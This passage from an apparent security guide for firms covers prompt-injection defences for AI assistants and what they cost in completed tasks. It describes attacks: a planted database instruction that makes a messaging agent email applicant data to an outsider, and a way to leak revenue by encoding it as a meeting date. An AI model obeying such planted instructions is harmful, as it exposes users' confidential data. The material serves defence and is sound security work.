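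GPT-4o-mini is an old model and easy to attack. With no defence, adaptive attacks succeeded 8.7% of the time against GPT-5.4-mini and 1.8% against Claude Haiku 4.5. On GPT-5.4-mini, PIGuard lowered the rate to 5.1% and CaMeL to 1.8%. Real attackers may be better equipped than the one in these tests. Ma and colleagues cite a study in which attackers who knew the defence and had ample resources beat most filters and prompt-based defences more than 90% of the time. That study did not test designs like CaMeL.

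With CaMeL's protection, GPT-5.4-mini completed 52.6% of ordinary tasks, down from 77.2%, and somebody has to write policies for each set of tools. Ma and colleagues also cite a newer benchmark with more open-ended tasks, on which agents using CaMeL completed none. ROPE reduced task completion far less, though some of its developers also worked on *AutoDojo*. Tallam and Miller add that using two models roughly doubles the number of model calls.

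On 112 industrial maintenance tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Most failures occurred because the planning model had to write the whole program before seeing any data. If a document shows that the task needs an extra step, the program can't add it.

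### When one agent calls another

Protecting each agent separately is not enough. Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated this with three agents that all used CaMeL. A coordinating agent got job applicants' details from a database agent and instructed a messaging agent to send a summary to a colleague. An instruction planted in the database ended up in the coordinator's request, so the messaging agent treated it as coming from its user and also emailed the details to an outsider. The invented firm would face the same problem if it connected its CRM assistant to the help-desk model.

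Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels. In 949 attack cases for each of five models, the average success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and zero with multi-CaMeL. Nearly all the successful attacks without CaMeL were against two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and none worked on GPT-5.5 even without protection. The attacks were fixed, so the zeros are weaker evidence than the same results against an attacker who adapts.

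### Data that leaves inside a permitted answer

Bhatt and colleagues object that CaMeL would not stop the attack in which Alice's assistant reveals a revenue of $7 million by proposing a meeting on 7 May. Alice asked for a reply to Bob, so replying is part of the plan. They add that an attacker can get around CaMeL's policies by disguising the data.

The objection holds for CaMeL without policies, which is how Peters-Gill and colleagues tested it, but it is less convincing against a policy based on where data came from. The interpreter would label the draft as derived from the revenue file. A rule that only people who may read a file can receive anything derived from it would then block the email, even though the text contains only a date. This rule is close to the check on every recipient's permissions that Bhatt and colleagues themselves recommend.

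Such a rule depends on complete labels, and CaMeL's interpreter can miss a connection when untrusted data only determines which branch of the program runs. Tallam and Miller also point out that a program can reveal a secret number by repeating a harmless action that many times. The bigger problem is that the rule would block most good replies to a client, because they draw on records the client can't open. The firm would have to let salespeople approve exceptions, and they might stop reading those requests too.

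A customer can't add CaMeL to a vendor's assistant, but it can use similar methods in agents it builds itself. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) introduces FIDES, an experimental feature of its toolkit for building agents. FIDES labels content as trusted or untrusted and by how confidential it is, then checks the labels before a tool runs. For example, an agent that has read a private file can't post a public comment unless a person approves it. Microsoft argues that this tracking can reduce how often people have to intervene. But FIDES treats unlabelled data sources as trusted and public, so one forgotten label can undo the protection. By default, it also treats the rest of a run as untrusted once untrusted text enters the conversation, which may block harmless work.

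### Logs that can reconstruct a leak

| Question after a leak | Record that answers it | Common gap |
|---|---|---|
| Who asked, and when? | User, time and application | The device |
| What did the assistant read? | Every file, email and record it opened | Who had permission to read them that day |
| Did outside text direct it? | The prompt and the retrieved passages | A warning flag covers only attacks that a filter recognised |
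| Which model and settings were in use? | Model version, agent version and administrators' changes | Versions that the vendor doesn't disclose |
| Where did the data go? | Sent messages, changed records and web requests | Requests from the vendor's own servers |

Microsoft's audit records for Copilot list the user, the time, the files and emails that Copilot accessed, and the model's name and version. They also flag any file in which Microsoft detected a planted instruction. However, they identify messages only by number, so an investigator needs Microsoft's separate eDiscovery tools to read a conversation. Copilot use in Teams may leave no audit record if transcripts are off.

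Microsoft keeps these records for 180 days by default, which can be too short. Cato first reported one of the ReLeak flaws on 29 July 2026 and published them in early December. A customer who began searching on publication day could look back only to early June, about seven weeks before that first report. According to Topedia's *Auditing Copilot agent changes with Microsoft Purview* (2026), the more expensive E5 licence extends the period to as much as 365 days. Customers can instead export the records regularly. For other companies' AI applications, Microsoft charges by the number of records.

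The firm should test its logs before it needs them. A tester asks the assistant about a canary document, then checks that the log lists it. Even a large vendor's logs need this test, since *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* describes a gap in the records for SharePoint files that Microsoft has since closed. For SearchLeak, Taler suggests looking for Copilot search links that contain page code or instructions to put data into image addresses.

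When someone reports a leak, the firm exports the logs first, because they expire. It then switches off the feature or connector, cancels the tokens involved, replaces any exposed passwords, and asks the vendor for records of its servers' outgoing requests. Full logs of prompts and answers are sensitive, so only investigators should be able to read them.

### When restricted data is in a model's weights

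| Measure for an internal model | Cost | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow the users | Some staff lose the model immediately | The data stays in the weights and in saved answers |
| Retrain without the data | Little computing for an adapter, but many hours of checking data and repeating tests | Copies of the old version |
| Replace the adapter with one trained on safer data, or return to the base model | Answers may be less useful | Copies of the old version |
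| Retire the model | The team loses the tool | Copies, backups and anything trained on its answers |

If a canary test or a user's complaint shows that a model reveals restricted data, the firm first takes the adapter out of service and replaces any exposed passwords. It then searches saved answers to find out who received what. Its lawyers need to know on the same day, because UK and EU law generally allows 72 hours to report a personal data breach to the regulator.

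Next, the firm looks for copies. Someone may have downloaded the adapter, merged it into a copy of the base model, or used its answers to train another model. The firm can find exact copies using the file hash in the inventory, but a merged model has a different hash, so the firm also has to check its training records. It keeps one sealed copy for the investigation and deletes it afterwards.

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain records. Retraining without those records does this exactly. Faster methods avoid retraining by adjusting the existing weights to make the unwanted text less likely, but their success is hard to prove because a password that one prompt fails to extract may appear in response to another. These methods can help, though they offer no guarantee. In the *Sleeping Secrets* experiments, a removal procedure made it much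 harder for further training to bring back email addresses.

Unlearning also requires a list of what to remove. The firm could list a password, but probably not a planned office closure that someone could infer from 12 ordinary tickets. Anyone who has copies of the model from before and after unlearning can compare them to look for what the firm wanted to hide.

A team that trained an adapter has little reason to accept these doubts, because unloading the adapter removes everything it learned, provided nobody has merged it into the base model. Unlearning makes more sense when a team has changed all the weights of a large model and can't afford to train it again. Even then, the firm should keep the restrictions on who may use the model.

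### Events that call for a new assessment

| Event | How the firm finds out | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| New model or supplier | Vendor's notice, subprocessor list, or an unfamiliar model name in the logs | Repeats the injection trials and asks about retention and location |
| New connector | List of OAuth grants | Checks Willison's three conditions and what the assistant can now change |
| Changed default | Release notes and settings | Checks the setting, then tests anything the feature can newly reach |
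| New training run | The firm's own register | Repeats the canary test and the before-and-after comparison |
| Changed ACL | Nightly comparison | Updates the adapter's users; checks sensitive files that have gained many readers |
| Disclosed flaw | Notices from vendors and researchers | Searches the logs, then tests the repaired route and similar ones |

The firm can automate some of this. Microsoft logs changes to the content and settings of agents that customers build in Copilot Studio. With an alert on those logs, the assessor would learn about a new tool the same day. Other vendors may not provide anything similar, so the firm still has to check their settings by hand.

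After most events, the firm has to repeat only a small part of the assessment. When an ACL changes, for example, a program can update the list of the adapter's users without an assessor. A new model in the CRM takes more work because the firm has to repeat the trials for every kind of outside text the assistant reads.

### A one-year schedule

The invented firm has 200 working days for assessment in 2027, not counting repairs. It has tested only ten of its 50 records, so it gives the others provisional ratings based on the inventory. Of all 50 records, 8 are rated High, 17 Medium and 25 Low.

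Each High record gets a six-day test twice a year, and each Medium record gets one three-day test. Each Low record gets half a day, enough to check its settings and run a short scripted test. The firm also picks three Low records at random for a three-day test, in case the provisional ratings are wrong.

| 2027 (invented) | High | Medium | Low | Fixed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–March | 48 days | – | – | Retire the old help-desk adapter by 28 February |
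| April–June | – | 27 days (9 records) | 6 days (12 records) | Test the logs with a canary |
| July–September | 48 days | – | – | Check for leftover copies of retired adapters |
| October–December | – | 24 days (8 records) | 15.5 days (13 records and the random tests) | Review all ratings |
| Total | 96 days | 51 days | 21.5 days | |

Records rated High are 16% of the inventory but take 48% of the time. If a repair lowers a record's rating to Medium after the first test, the firm cancels the second test and saves six days. The CRM will probably need both tests, since its assistant still reads emails from outsiders.

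The remaining 31.5 days are for unplanned events. If the model supplier behind 20 of the firm's applications releases a new model, repeating the injection trials would take 20 days, at one day per application. A second such release would leave the firm 8.5 days short, and the firm would postpone some of the routine Low checks to make up the difference.
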